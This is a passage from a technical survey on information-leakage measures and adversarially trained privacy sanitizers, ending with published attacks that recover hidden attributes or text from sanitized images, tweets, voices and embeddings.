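For each possible output z, the designer takes the highest probability with which any input produces it, then adds these probabilities up. No secret U can raise the attacker's chance of guessing correctly by a larger factor than this sum. Let m be the probability of the most likely value of U, which is the attacker's chance of success without seeing the output. The probability that U takes some value u and the output is z is a weighted sum of p(z|x) over the inputs, where the weight on x is the probability that x and u occur together. These weights add up to at most m, so the probability is at most m · max_x p(z|x). Adding over all outputs shows that the attacker's chance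 of success is at most m times the sum in the formula.

Some secret also reaches this limit. Suppose 75% of photographs are of one type and 25% are of another. Splitting the common type at random into three equal parts gives four parts in total, each with a 25% chance. Let the secret U be the part a photograph belongs to. A blind guess is right 25% of the time. An attacker who sees z guesses a part of whichever type is most likely to produce z, which multiplies the chance of being right by the full factor.

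Maximal leakage covers secrets the designer never thought of because its formula doesn't contain U. It also depends only on which inputs are possible in the population, not on how common they are. Issa and colleagues prove that the value stays the same if the attacker chooses the secret after seeing Z, makes several guesses, needs only an approximate answer, or tries to maximize some other non-negative gain. Kurri, Sankar and Kosut (2022), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions*, add attackers whose reward is any non-negative function of the probability they gave to the truth. Maximal leakage is an upper limit for all of them. They also discuss maximal α-leakage, a family of measures with a parameter α, which equals mutual information at α = 1 and approaches maximal leakage as α grows without limit.

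If the phone sends only "smiling" or "not smiling", the sum is at most 2 and the leakage at most 1 bit. An attacker with a one-in-a-million chance of guessing who the user is can then improve it to two in a million at best. This is a useful guarantee about identity, and local DP can't give it, because an exact answer has no finite ε. But the same guarantee doesn't protect ethnicity when there are two groups of equal size, because doubling a 50% chance gives certainty.

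Issa and colleagues concede that maximal leakage doesn't reflect how sensitive the leaked information is. If Alice tells Bob whether she has a stigmatized disease, the maximal leakage is one bit, the same as if she had told him whether she was born on an even-numbered day. They recommend maximal leakage for secrets that are hard to guess, such as passwords, and suggest differential privacy where leaking a single bit would be a serious breach.

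Part of the trouble is only the scale. For a binary S, the sum over outputs of the larger of p₁(z) and p₀(z) equals one plus the total variation distance, so

L(S→Z) = log₂(1 + Adv)

where Adv is the best possible attacker's advantage. One bit is then the maximum and means complete exposure. A designer who computes the leakage about S itself, and remembers that the scale ends at 1, learns exactly what the advantage would have shown.

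### Two ways to release one bit

The differences between the measures are easy to see when mechanisms are applied to a uniform random bit. One mechanism is the earlier randomized response, which gives the true answer 3/4 of the time. Another, rare disclosure, reveals the bit 1% of the time and otherwise sends a blank. The last row of the table adds the noisier randomized response from above, which gives the true answer 55.9% of the time. The ε column uses base-2 logarithms, like the other columns, so the earlier ln 3 appears as 1.585.

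| Mechanism | Mutual information (bits) | Maximal leakage (bits) | Local-DP ε (base 2) | Best advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized response, 75% true | 0.189 | 0.585 | 1.585 | 0.50 |
| Rare disclosure, 1% | 0.010 | 0.014 | infinite | 0.01 |
| Randomized response, 55.9% true | 0.010 | 0.161 | 0.341 | 0.118 |

If a million people use each mechanism, an attacker facing 75% randomized response guesses about 750,000 bits correctly but can't be sure of any of them. With rare disclosure, the attacker guesses only about 505,000 correctly, barely more than by tossing a coin, but knows 10,000 people's bits for certain. Mutual information and maximal leakage average over outputs, so rare disclosure scores as far more private by these measures. Local DP is defined by the worst output, so by that standard rare disclosure gives no protection at all.

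Whether an average is the right measure depends on the harm. Someone worried about a company profiling its whole user base might accept rare disclosures, but the 10,000 people whose diagnosis it published would not. Issa and colleagues similarly say that an average is unsuitable when the secret is someone's medical data.

The noisier randomized response has the same mutual information as rare disclosure but twelve times the advantage. So mutual information doesn't determine the advantage, even for a single uniform bit.

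The three measures do always come in the same order:

I(X;Z) ≤ L(X→Z) ≤ ε / ln 2

Mutual information is the average of log₂(p(z|x)/p(z)), where p(z) is the overall probability of the output z. Replacing p(z|x) with its largest value over all inputs can only raise this average. Taking the logarithm after averaging instead of before can only raise it further, and the result is the formula for maximal leakage, so mutual information is at most maximal leakage. Local DP makes the largest p(z|x) at most e^ε times the smallest, and so at most e^ε · p(z). Summing over z gives at most e^ε, so maximal leakage is at most log₂(e^ε).

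A small ε therefore guarantees that the other two measures are small. Small values of those two don't guarantee a small ε, as rare disclosure shows. Issa and colleagues also prove that no fixed multiple of mutual information is an upper bound on maximal leakage. The ratio of maximal leakage to mutual information is 16 in the last row of the table, and it grows without limit as the answers become noisier.

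The order holds for local DP, which covers the whole input. For a database, however, *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) points out that the total information in a differentially private release can grow with the number of people. If 10,000 people each answer by 75% randomized response and their true answers are independent and evenly split, the responses together carry about 1,900 bits about the true answers, although each person still has the same guarantee.

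### Leakage for each output

The obvious remedy for a misleading average is to calculate the leakage separately for each output. Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, define it as

ℓ(X→z) = log₂ max_x [ p(x|z) / p(x) ]

This is the largest factor by which seeing z raises the probability of any particular input, and no secret that depends on X becomes easier to guess by a larger factor. The motivating example is a secret with three equally likely values, A, B and C. In one mechanism, A always produces output 1, B produces 1 or 2 with equal probability, and C produces 2 or 3 with equal probability. A second mechanism reports the true value two-thirds of the time and each wrong value one-sixth of the time. Both have a maximal leakage of 1 bit, but in the first, output 3 can only come from C.

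The noisy report has a pointwise leakage of 1 bit for every output, but the other mechanism's is 1 bit for output 1, 0.585 bits for output 2 and 1.585 bits for output 3, which appears one time in six. Maximal leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the average of the corresponding factors (2, 1.5 and 3), weighted by how often each output occurs. That average is 2, so the maximal leakage is 1 bit.

A designer can then cap the leakage of every output, or let leakage exceed the cap with some small probability δ. Saeidian and colleagues show that an attacker can sometimes process the outputs so that this probability rises above δ. They propose a stricter version, event maximal leakage, to prevent this.

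For rare disclosure of a uniform bit, the worst output leaks 1 bit and the blank leaks nothing. This describes the mechanism better than either 0.014 or infinity. But pointwise leakage also depends on the population. If only 1% of people have the value 1, the same mechanism multiplies the attacker's belief that the value is 1 by 100 when it reveals a 1, and the leakage rises to 6.6 bits.

### Which distribution?

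The main objection to these measures is that mutual information and pointwise leakage are only as accurate as the distribution used to compute them. Maximal leakage from X avoids this problem, but the leakage about a named S depends, like the Pufferfish condition, on how vectors are distributed within each group, and estimating that from samples is a separate problem.

Even if the designer knows the population distribution exactly, an attacker may know more about a particular user. Suppose half of the photographs from each of two ethnic groups are taken indoors, and the app releases one bit, which is 1 if the user belongs to the first group and the photograph was taken indoors, or if neither is true, and 0 otherwise. The bit is independent of ethnicity, so the mutual information between them is zero. But anyone who knows where the photograph was taken can determine the user's ethnicity from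 the bit. This release would not satisfy local DP, because the bit has no noise. Issa and colleagues define a conditional form of maximal leakage that would also detect the problem, but the designer has to know which extra facts the attacker has.

Supporters reply that knowledge of the data is often available and that ignoring it is wasteful. For location data, Saeidian and colleagues point out, population density maps provide the distribution. Nothing comparable exists for face photographs, so the reply is weaker there.

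Grosse, Saeidian and colleagues (2026), in *Contraction and Statistical Inference under Privacy for Uniformly Bounded Distributions*, offer a compromise between knowing the distribution and assuming nothing. They require the cap on pointwise leakage to hold for every distribution in which each possible input has at least some minimum probability c. One of their examples is equivalent to a survey about four age bands in which each person names, at random, one band they are not in. Nobody names their own band, so that answer has probability zero and local DP's ε is infinite, as it would be if everyone stated their own band. The paper shows that adding the slack term δ doesn't solve this.

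With four equally common bands, though, an answer only raises the chance of each remaining band from 1/4 to 1/3. If every band holds at least 20% of people, no answer can raise any band's chance by a factor of more than 1.67. This guarantee holds even if the exact shares are unknown, but it weakens if one band can be very common. When 70% of people are in one band and 10% are in each of the others, an answer that rules out the common band raises the chance of each remaining band from 10% to 33%.

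Lowering c to zero leads back to local DP. Issa and colleagues prove that ε-local DP is the same as capping the leakage of every output for every possible distribution of X. In randomized response with 75% true answers, a "yes" multiplies the attacker's belief that the truth is yes by 1.5 if half the population would truthfully say yes, by 2.5 if 10% would, and by 2.94 if 1% would. The factor approaches 3, which is e^ε, as true yeses become rarer.

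Grosse and colleagues also show how to convert a cap into a local-DP guarantee when c is above zero. For randomized response where each true answer has a probability of at least 10%, the factor of 2.5 converts to ε = ln 4, slightly worse than the true ln 3. The conversion works only for caps below a threshold. The age-band survey has no finite ε, so its cap must be above that threshold.

A similar equivalence holds for an attacker who keeps guessing until they are right. Kurri, Managoli and Prabhakaran (2024), in *Maximal Guesswork Leakage*, prove that e^ε is the largest factor by which one output can reduce the expected number of guesses, over all secrets and all distributions of X. At ε = ln 3, an attacker who would have needed 300 guesses on average still needs at least 100 on average after seeing the output.

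### Databases

For databases, the connection to DP depends on whether people's records are related. *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2025) reports that ε-DP is equivalent to capping the pointwise leakage about each record at ε for every distribution with independent records. DP therefore protects independent records against the same wide range of attackers as a cap on pointwise leakage does.

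If the records are correlated, the equivalence fails. The paper proves that for any ε above zero there are databases and pure ε-DP mechanisms that leak almost as much about one person's entry as publishing the entry would. Its example is a medical database in which Bob's sensitive attribute is a number j and the database contains 10,000 × j cancer patients. Adding Laplace noise for ε = 0.1 changes the count by about 14 patients, so an attacker who knows the pattern can recover j by dividing the noisy count by 10,000 and rounding. The example is artificial, but it quantifies the earlier warning about infectious diseases, because the leak can come arbitrarily close to full disclosure.

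*Predictability as a Fine-Grained Measure for Privacy* (2026) connects DP to mutual information by assuming an attacker who already knows every record except one. The attacker gives probabilities for the answer to a yes-or-no question about the missing record and is scored with the same logarithmic penalty as in the privacy funnel. If seeing the release lowers the attacker's average penalty by at most γ for every such question, then the release satisfies mutual-information DP at level γ. This variant of DP limits the information about one person's record, given everyone else's, only on average over outputs, so a rare output can still reveal the record.

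## How is a sanitizer trained against an attacker?

A designer has to estimate I(S;Z) from examples to keep it small for face vectors. A learned sanitizer does this with an attacker, a second network that learns to predict S from Z while the encoder trains. Training adjusts the encoder so that the attacker fails but Z stays useful for detecting smiles.

### Where the idea came from

The method came out of work on classifiers that have to handle unfamiliar data, such as one trained on film reviews and then used on book reviews. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, trained an encoder whose vectors didn't show which of two sources an input came from. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, trained one to hide a sensitive attribute instead. They mainly wanted fair decisions, but also used the method to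 remove surnames printed on pictures of faces.

Hamm (2016), in *Minimax Filter*, trained a filter against an attacker so that people could run it on their own data before releasing the data to a recipient they don't trust. Huang, Kairouz and colleagues (2017), in *Context-Aware Generative Adversarial Privacy*, trained a sanitizer that releases an altered version of the data instead of a vector made for one task. The sanitizer makes the attacker do as badly as possible while keeping the average distortion of the data below a fixed limit.

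### One training step

Training involves an encoder f, a task head h that predicts smiling from Z, and a training-time attacker g that predicts ethnicity from Z. Each step starts with a batch of photographs labelled for smiling and ethnicity. The encoder computes a vector for each photograph, and the task head and attacker each turn that vector into a probability. Each receives the logarithmic penalty described earlier, −log₂ q, where q is the probability it gave to the true answer. The losses L_Y and L_S are the average penalties of the task head and the attacker.

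The training program then computes the gradient of each loss, which measures how a small change to each weight would alter that loss. It uses these gradients to adjust the task head to lower L_Y, the attacker to lower L_S, and the encoder to lower L_Y but raise L_S. The encoder and the attacker can be trained in opposite directions on L_S because a gradient reversal layer sits between them. This layer, which *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) describes, passes Z to the attacker unchanged but multiplies the attacker's gradient by −λ before it reaches the encoder.

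Suppose raising one coordinate of Z lowers the task loss at a rate of 0.1 and the attacker's loss at a rate of 0.2, because it carries information about both smiling and ethnicity. With λ = 1, the encoder's combined loss changes at a rate of −0.1 + 0.2 = +0.1, so the encoder learns to lower the coordinate. With λ = 0.25, the rate is −0.1 + 0.05 = −0.05, so the encoder learns to raise it, even though this helps the attacker.

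The whole procedure looks for a solution to

min over f and h, max over g, of  L_Y(f, h) − λ · L_S(f, g)

The attacker's loss appears with a minus sign, so the attacker maximizes this expression by minimizing its loss. The weight λ sets how much task loss the designer will accept for each bit added to the attacker's loss. At λ = 0, this is ordinary training. If λ is very large, the encoder does best by sending the same vector for everyone, which hides S perfectly but is useless for the task. Hamm puts the weight on the task loss instead, and the weight of 10 in the experiments corresponds to λ = 0.1.

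If S and Y are the same fact, the two losses are equal once both networks are fully trained, and the expression becomes (1 − λ) times that loss. The encoder then reveals everything about the fact when λ is below 1 and nothing about it when λ is above 1. When S and Y are only partly related, compromises between these extremes are possible.

### Keeping the attacker competent

The encoder learns from the attacker's errors, so the attacker must improve as the encoder changes. Edwards and Storkey found that a very strong attacker gives the encoder only weak gradients, while a very weak one gives it uninformative gradients. They usually alternated between updating the attacker and updating the other networks. Sometimes they got better results by pausing updates to the attacker when its accuracy rose above a threshold, such as 90%, and pausing updates to the encoder when the attacker's accuracy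 fell below a lower one, such as 60%.

Hamm trains the attacker almost to its optimum before each encoder update. A theorem by John Danskin justifies this. If there is a single best attacker, one can hold it fixed when calculating which small change to the encoder would most reduce the attacker's performance, even though the attacker will adapt afterwards. With neural networks, training may not find the best attacker, so the procedure becomes a heuristic.

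*Learning Anonymized Representations with Adversarial Neural Networks* (Feutry, Piantanida and colleagues, 2018) compares updating all the networks at once with alternating the updates, using handwritten digits with the writer's identity as the secret. Updating all the networks at once gave either light anonymization or anonymization so strong that little useful information survived. Alternating the updates gave compromises between these extremes.

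Feutry and colleagues also fixed a flaw in the objective of maximizing the attacker's loss. When two groups are the same size, random guessing gives an attacker a loss of 1 bit per person, but giving the true answer a probability of only 1% gives a loss of 6.6 bits. An encoder trained to maximize this loss can therefore gain by making the attacker confidently wrong, although anyone could reverse such an attacker's answers. They instead trained the encoder to bring the attacker's loss close to that of random guessing.

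On pictures of six cartoon characters, this reduced accuracy at identifying the character from 99.97% to 63.63%, while accuracy at recognizing the facial expression fell only from 97.36% to 96.05%. Random guessing would identify the character 19.83% of the time, which means that much of the information about identity remained. On only 213 photographs of real faces, identification accuracy fell from 44.59% to 21.62%, but expression recognition also fell, from 39.19% to 25.68%.

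### What the game would reach with unlimited networks and data

Suppose the attacker can be any function of Z and trains on unlimited data. For a fixed encoder, its loss then falls to H(S|Z), the lowest average penalty possible, as in the privacy funnel. Any other attacker's loss is higher by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities of S given Z and its own. In the same way, the best task head has a loss of H(Y|Z), so only the encoder is left to choose:

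min over f of  H(Y|Z) − λ · H(S|Z)

The encoder maximizes the remaining uncertainty about ethnicity, with a penalty for uncertainty about smiling. H(Y) and H(S) depend only on the population, so this is the same as maximizing I(Y;Z) − λ · I(S;Z). This objective is a form of the privacy funnel that penalizes leakage instead of setting a limit on it.

Mutual information appears here because of the logarithmic penalty. Huang, Kairouz and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Privacy*, show that if the penalty is instead 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, the game minimizes the best possible attacker's chance of guessing correctly. This 0-or-1 penalty is hard to train with, because a small change to a network's weights usually changes none of its guesses. In their 2017 paper, they trained with the logarithmic penalty and then tested the result against the best possible attacker.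 On two toy models, one of binary data and one of a Gaussian mixture, the trained mechanisms matched the theoretically optimal ones. The game can therefore reach its ideal solution when the data, unlike photographs, are simple enough for that solution to be calculated.

### A minimum error for every attacker

Zhao and colleagues turn the remaining uncertainty into a limit on attackers. Write H for H(S|Z) and let S be binary. Their Theorem 3.1 states that any attacker who guesses S from Z is wrong with probability at least

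H / (2 log₂(6/H))

The theorem holds because a guess made from Z cannot contain more information about S than Z does. Someone who sees only the guess therefore has at least H bits of uncertainty about S, and learning whether the guess is wrong would remove all of it. If the guess is wrong with probability e, learning this resolves at most −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits, so this quantity must be at least H. No simple formula gives the smallest e that satisfies this condition, so the theorem uses a simpler expression that is always lower.

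| H(S\|Z) in bits | Minimum error from the theorem | Minimum error from the exact condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 16.4% | 31.6% |
| 0.5 | 7.0% | 11.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 1.3% |

The simplification makes the theorem's lower bound on attacker error loose. When Z reveals nothing about membership in two equal groups, every attacker is wrong half the time, but the theorem guarantees an error of only at least 19.3%. In the earlier toy example with vectors a, b and c, H is 0.85 bits and the theorem guarantees an error of at least 15%, while the best possible attacker is wrong 30% of the time.

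The theorem allows the attacker unlimited computing power, but one of its other conditions is that the attacker has no information about S beyond what Z reveals. Zhao and colleagues write this as I(Ŝ;S|Z) = 0, where Ŝ is the guess. The released bit in the earlier example combined a user's ethnicity with whether the photograph was taken indoors. That bit alone leaves H at 1, so the theorem guarantees an error of at least 19.3%, but an attacker who also knows whether the photograph was taken indoors is never wrong.

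H must also be the true conditional entropy for the people who use the encoder. In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues substitute a trained attacker's loss, which tends to overstate H and therefore the guarantee. Finally, the theorem sets a minimum for the attacker's unweighted error rate across everyone. If only one person in ten has S = 1, the highest minimum it can guarantee is 6.4%, which is below the 10% error rate of an attacker who always answers "0".

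### Bounding mutual information directly

Some designers train the encoder to lower an estimate of I(S;Z) instead of training it against an attacker's guesses. *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation* (2020) gets this estimate from a network trained to distinguish real pairs of Z and S from mismatched ones. The better the network distinguishes them, the higher the estimate. But the estimate is a lower bound on the leak, as is H(S) minus an attacker's loss, so a weak network can give a low estimate even when the leak is large.

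*Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018) derives an upper bound and needs no attacker. Z depends on S only through the photograph, so

I(S;Z) = I(X;Z) − I(X;Z|S)

Training limits the first term by keeping the randomized encoder's outputs close to one common distribution. It raises the second by having a decoder rebuild the photograph from Z and S. The decoder receives S separately, so Z doesn't need to contain it. Minimizing an upper bound is safer in principle, but this bound includes H(X|S), which nobody knows for photographs. That term is constant, so it doesn't affect training, but without it the designer can't calculate how many bits the finished encoder might leak. *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018) also gives S to the decoder and adds an attacker.

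### Maximum-entropy training

Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, train the encoder to maximize the entropy of the attacker's answer instead of its penalty, which pushes the answer towards equal probabilities for every value of S. They do this because an uneven answer can receive the same penalty as an even one but may still contain information about S. For example, if S has three values and the first is true, an attacker who assigns them probabilities of 0.33, 0.17 and 0.5 receives the same penalty as one who assigns 0.33 to each. The encoder's update doesn't use the true value of S, so the encoder can learn from photographs without ethnicity labels, although training the attacker still requires some labels.

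They prove that if S and Y are independent, the best encoder makes the best attacker's answer uniform. This can hold only if the groups are equally common, because a perfect attacker's probabilities must average to the groups' true shares. Against a perfect attacker, the average entropy of its answers is H(S|Z), the same quantity as in the original game, so the two methods differ only when the attacker is imperfect. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, maximum-entropy training lost a lot of accuracy at large λ and could become unstable, while gradient reversal was often steadier.

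*Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) refines this method for secrets with many possible values, such as a person's identity. The encoder produces two vectors, one for the task and a residual one for the private information, and the designer discards the residual vector after training. Each vector has a predictor for the information it should contain and an attacker for the information it shouldn't. Plain entropy rewards confusion among all identities equally, and an encoder can easily hide the differences between people who look similar while leaving obvious differences in place, or the reverse. The paper's "focal entropy" treats the most similar identities as a separate group, spreads the attacker's probabilities evenly within that group and within the rest, and gives more weight to each similar identity.

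Klein and Nabi tested focal entropy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes grouped into 20 categories. The task was to recognize the category, and the secret was the exact class. Focal entropy gave a task accuracy of 82% and an attacker accuracy of 16%, compared with 70% and 16% for plain entropy. No useful encoder could reach the 1% attacker accuracy that Klein and Nabi describe as ideal. An attacker who identifies the category correctly 82% of the time and picks one of its five classes at random is right 16.4% of the time, so the task itself makes roughly all of the remaining leak unavoidable.

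The other test used celebrity photographs, with 40 facial attributes as the task and the person's identity as the secret. When the sanitizer was trained without an attacker, a classifier identified the person 75.1% of the time. Plain entropy reduced this to 6.1% and focal entropy to 0.7%, with a task accuracy of 90% for both. A classifier with about twice the capacity of the training-time attacker reached 0.9%. There are 10,177 identities, so 0.7% is about 70 times the rate of random guessing, though some of this may again come from the attributes that the task requires. Klein and Nabi acknowledge that they can't guarantee privacy against every unseen attacker.

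### The designers' case

The main argument for these methods is that they protect the fact people want hidden. Unlike local DP, a sanitizer removes only what helps to predict S. Hamm shows how to protect several secrets at once by giving each its own attacker and weight. The finished encoder also needs no noise, so the same photograph always gives the same output.

Hamm tested this approach on summary statistics of speech recordings. Before filtering, a classifier could identify which of 43 people was speaking 62% of the time. After filtering, it did little better than the 2% expected by chance, while another classifier could still tell happy speech from other emotions about as well as before. Using noise alone to stop such attacks made the data much less useful. However, the attackers were all logistic regressions, simple classifiers that weigh each coordinate separately and add up the results.

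Hamm also proves that, for linear filters and attackers, the gap between the learned filter's performance on new people and that of the best linear filter shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N training examples. A filter trained on enough data is therefore unlikely to work only on the people in the training set. But the proof covers only linear attackers, and *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) warns that a stronger attacker than the one used in training may still recover S.

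Hamm concedes that the guarantee is weaker than DP because it holds only on average and only for the chosen secret. If people later decide another attribute is sensitive, the vectors they have already released may expose it. Hamm therefore also proposes adding noise to the filtered vector, so that local DP gives some protection to everything else in the photograph.

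## What have later attackers recovered from sanitized representations?

A learned sanitizer is trained against an attacker, which usually fails by the end of training. To test whether other attackers also fail, researchers freeze the encoder and train a new attacker on its vectors. They have done this for text, faces, medical records and voices, and the new attacker nearly always recovers some of the information the sanitizer was meant to remove. The amount ranges from barely more than chance to almost everything an attacker could recover without the sanitizer.

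### A second attacker on the same tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained small encoders on tweets. One task was to classify tweets as positive or negative, using labels based on emoji that they then deleted from the text. Another was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user. The attributes to hide were the writer's race, gender and age group, and the data were balanced so that a blind guess was right half the time. An automatic method assigned the race labels using the writer's location and the words of the tweet, so wording predicts race unusually well in these data.

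Elazar and Goldberg trained the sanitizers with gradient reversal. In the experiment on sentiment and race, the training-time attacker was right 49.0% of the time after 50 passes through the data, about what guessing would achieve. They then trained a new attacker with the same architecture on the same tweets, and it was right 56.0% of the time. On 166,000 tweets not used to train the sanitizer, the figure rose to 59.7%.

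| Task | Secret | Attacker's accuracy without a sanitizer | New attacker's accuracy with a sanitizer | Task accuracy without and with a sanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

Sanitizing removed some information. In the first row, it cut the later attacker's advantage from 0.29 to 0.12. But for gender the advantage fell only from 0.20 to 0.17, although the training-time attacker's accuracy was again close to 50%. Anyone who looked only at the training-time attacker's accuracy would have concluded that all four sanitizers worked about equally well.

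The sanitizer failed to remove the information even from the tweets it trained on, so its failure was not limited to new tweets. Elazar and Goldberg showed this by training attackers on 90% of the sanitizer's training tweets and testing them on the other 10%. The attackers were right between 58.1% and 64.3% of the time.

Strengthening the training-time attacker sometimes reduced the leak but never removed it, and no setting worked best everywhere. With sentiment as the task and race as the protected attribute, increasing the attacker's hidden units from 300 to as many as 8,000 didn't help, and neither did changing its weight in the objective. At the highest weight, the encoder could no longer detect sentiment. Training against five attackers at once reduced the later attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, the best result for this pair, but with ten the encoder couldn't learn the task. Larger attackers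 and higher weights helped more when the protected attribute was gender or age.

These averages also hide differences between tweets. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment and race experiment ten times from different random starting points and trained ten new attackers. At least nine attackers made the same prediction for 946 of the roughly 10,000 test tweets, and that prediction was correct for 776 of them (82%). This suggests that the average understates the risk for people whose wording is distinctive, although the attack isn't practical because a real attacker would usually see vectors from only one encoder.

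### Faces, scenes, reviews and medical records

A year later, Song and Shmatikov ran a similar check on more kinds of data. They tested sanitizers trained against an attacker. For images and medical records, they also tested sanitizers trained without one, by limiting an upper bound on mutual information. Their later attacker had the same architecture as the attacker used in training and half as many labelled examples as the encoder's training set.

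They then tried a second attack on the same vectors. The attacker first trains a network to predict the secret from raw inputs. Next, they train a converter to turn the sanitized vector for a photograph into the vector that this network gives for the same photograph. Finally, they train a classifier on the converted vectors. This attack requires no more access than the first.

The table gives the attackers' accuracy in percent. "Chance" means always guessing the most common answer.

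| Secret | Chance | No sanitizer | Trained against an attacker | Same, second attack | Mutual-information bound | Same, second attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, from a face | 42.5 | 62.2 | 53.3 | 59.4 | 53.3 | 54.3 |
| Identity, from a face | 1.4 | 33.7 | 30.2 | 40.4 | 10.6 | 16.4 |
| Type of scene | 1.4 | 31.0 | 12.6 | 19.7 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Age, from medical records | 16.0 | 32.5 | 32.0 | 32.6 | 26.6 | 27.1 |
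| Author of a tweet | 6.9 | 38.5 | 34.3 | 36.6 | – | – |
| Author of a review | 15.9 | 33.1 | 27.3 | 31.4 | – | – |

For race, the sanitizer trained against an attacker seemed to remove almost half of the attacker's gain over chance. A second attack recovered about two-thirds of that loss. For identity, the second attack did better on sanitized vectors than the first had done on unsanitized ones. These are two different attacks, so the comparison doesn't show that sanitizing made the leak worse.

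The sanitizers also affected task accuracy very unevenly. Accuracy at recognizing gender from the faces in the first row fell only from 90.4% to 90.2% when the sanitizer trained against an attacker. For tweets, where the task was to predict the author's age, accuracy fell from 76.2% to 58.0%, yet the later attacker could still identify the author of about a third of the tweets. Putting more weight on the training-time attacker didn't stop the leakage, and on one set of faces and on the reviews it made the later attacker more accurate.

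These results were much worse than those in a 2017 paper by Qizhe Xie and colleagues, which reported success with the same kind of training. Song and Shmatikov point out that the earlier test used logistic regression, a weaker attacker than the network the sanitizer was trained to defeat.

Song and Shmatikov also studied attributes that a sanitizer's designer has no examples of. They trained gender classifiers without a sanitizer, each on faces of one race only, and then gave them faces of four races. An attacker could infer race from the resulting vectors with 60.8% to 62.0% accuracy, almost the same as for a classifier trained on all four races (62.2%). A training-time attacker can't learn to tell races apart from photographs of one race, so training the encoder against it can't hide the difference. A company that trained its smile detector on an unrepresentative set of faces would have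 this problem with any group missing from the set.

### An encoding that won a prize

InstaHide, which won a Bell Labs Prize, was a 2020 proposal for letting someone train an image classifier on private pictures without seeing them. It blends each private picture with several others and randomly flips the signs of the pixel values. The result looks like noise to a person, but a network can still learn from it. Unlike the sanitizers above, InstaHide uses a fixed procedure and aims to hide the whole picture instead of one attribute.

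InstaHide's designers published a challenge consisting of 5,000 encoded images made from 100 private ones. In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) recovered nearly identical copies of all 100. Having 50 encodings of each private image helped, but their second attack usually worked on a single encoding if the attacker knew which public images had been blended into it. Blending in more images made the main attack stronger. They call resistance to this kind of reconstruction arguably the weakest form of privacy one could expect.

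### Rebuilding text from its embedding

Attackers have also become much better at reconstructing text. Song and Raghunathan's 2020 attack recovered many of a text's words, but not their order. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues introduced vec2text, which often recovers the exact sentence. One network makes a first guess at the text. The attacker runs this guess through the encoder, and a second network compares the resulting vector with the stolen one and revises the guess. The attacker can repeat this step many times. In its best setting, the method recovered 92% of texts of 32 tokens (roughly 24 words) exactly, according to Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*

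Elaasar and Lopes trained the same attack on three encoders, including newer commercial ones from OpenAI and Mistral. They tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, with 800 texts in each of five categories, and allowed at most five revisions. Ignoring capitalization and leading or trailing spaces, the attack exactly recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general instructions from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. It recovered 31.6% and 18.5% from Mistral's encoder, and 14.8% and 11.1% from an older open one. Many of the inexact reconstructions were still close in meaning to the original texts.

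The health figure comes from prompts that contained words such as "symptom" or "vaccine". Their phrasing was often repetitive, so a doctor's notes might be harder to recover. The rates are lower than 92%, but this doesn't show that newer encoders are safer, because the texts and settings were different. Training the attack on OpenAI's encoder took about two and a half days on five graphics cards, so a small company could do it.

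Other work has reduced the number of leaked samples an attacker needs. *ALGEN* (2025) reports that earlier attacks that generate whole sentences needed a huge number, 100,000 in one case. Its attack first trains a text generator on public data, using an encoder the attacker controls. A few leaked vectors are then enough to learn a linear map from the victim's vectors to the attacker's, and the generator turns the mapped vectors into text.

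In *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025), the attacker trains the correction network once, on their own encoder, and can then use it against other encoders, including ones built later. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, a method from the same year that has no training stage and needs no leaked pairs of texts and vectors. An off-the-shelf language model generates candidate sentences, and the attacker queries the victim's encoder to learn which ones best fit the stolen vector.

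All the attacks that *Embedding Inference Attack* compares still need either access to the encoder, which any user of the smile app would have, or a set of leaked pairs.

Elaasar and Lopes attacked encoders that had no defence. Their results show how capable an attacker a text sanitizer now has to withstand, but not how well a sanitizer would have resisted it. By comparison, the attacker that Elazar and Goldberg used in 2018 was a network with a single hidden layer that produced one yes-or-no answer.

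### Anonymized voices

The VoicePrivacy Challenges, a series of competitions that began in 2020, provide the most systematic record of later attackers. Participants build systems that make a recording sound as if someone else were speaking, while keeping the words and, since 2024, the emotion. The output is an altered recording instead of a vector, and the secret is the speaker's identity. The attacker has other recordings of a person and tries to tell whether that person is the speaker in an anonymized recording.

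The organizers score privacy by the equal error rate, which is the attacker's error rate when its threshold for deciding "same speaker" is set so that it wrongly accepts different speakers at the same rate as it wrongly rejects the same speaker. The equal error rate is 50% for an attacker who learns nothing and 0% for a perfect one. The attacker's advantage at that threshold is one minus twice the error rate, so an equal error rate of 25% means an advantage of 0.50.

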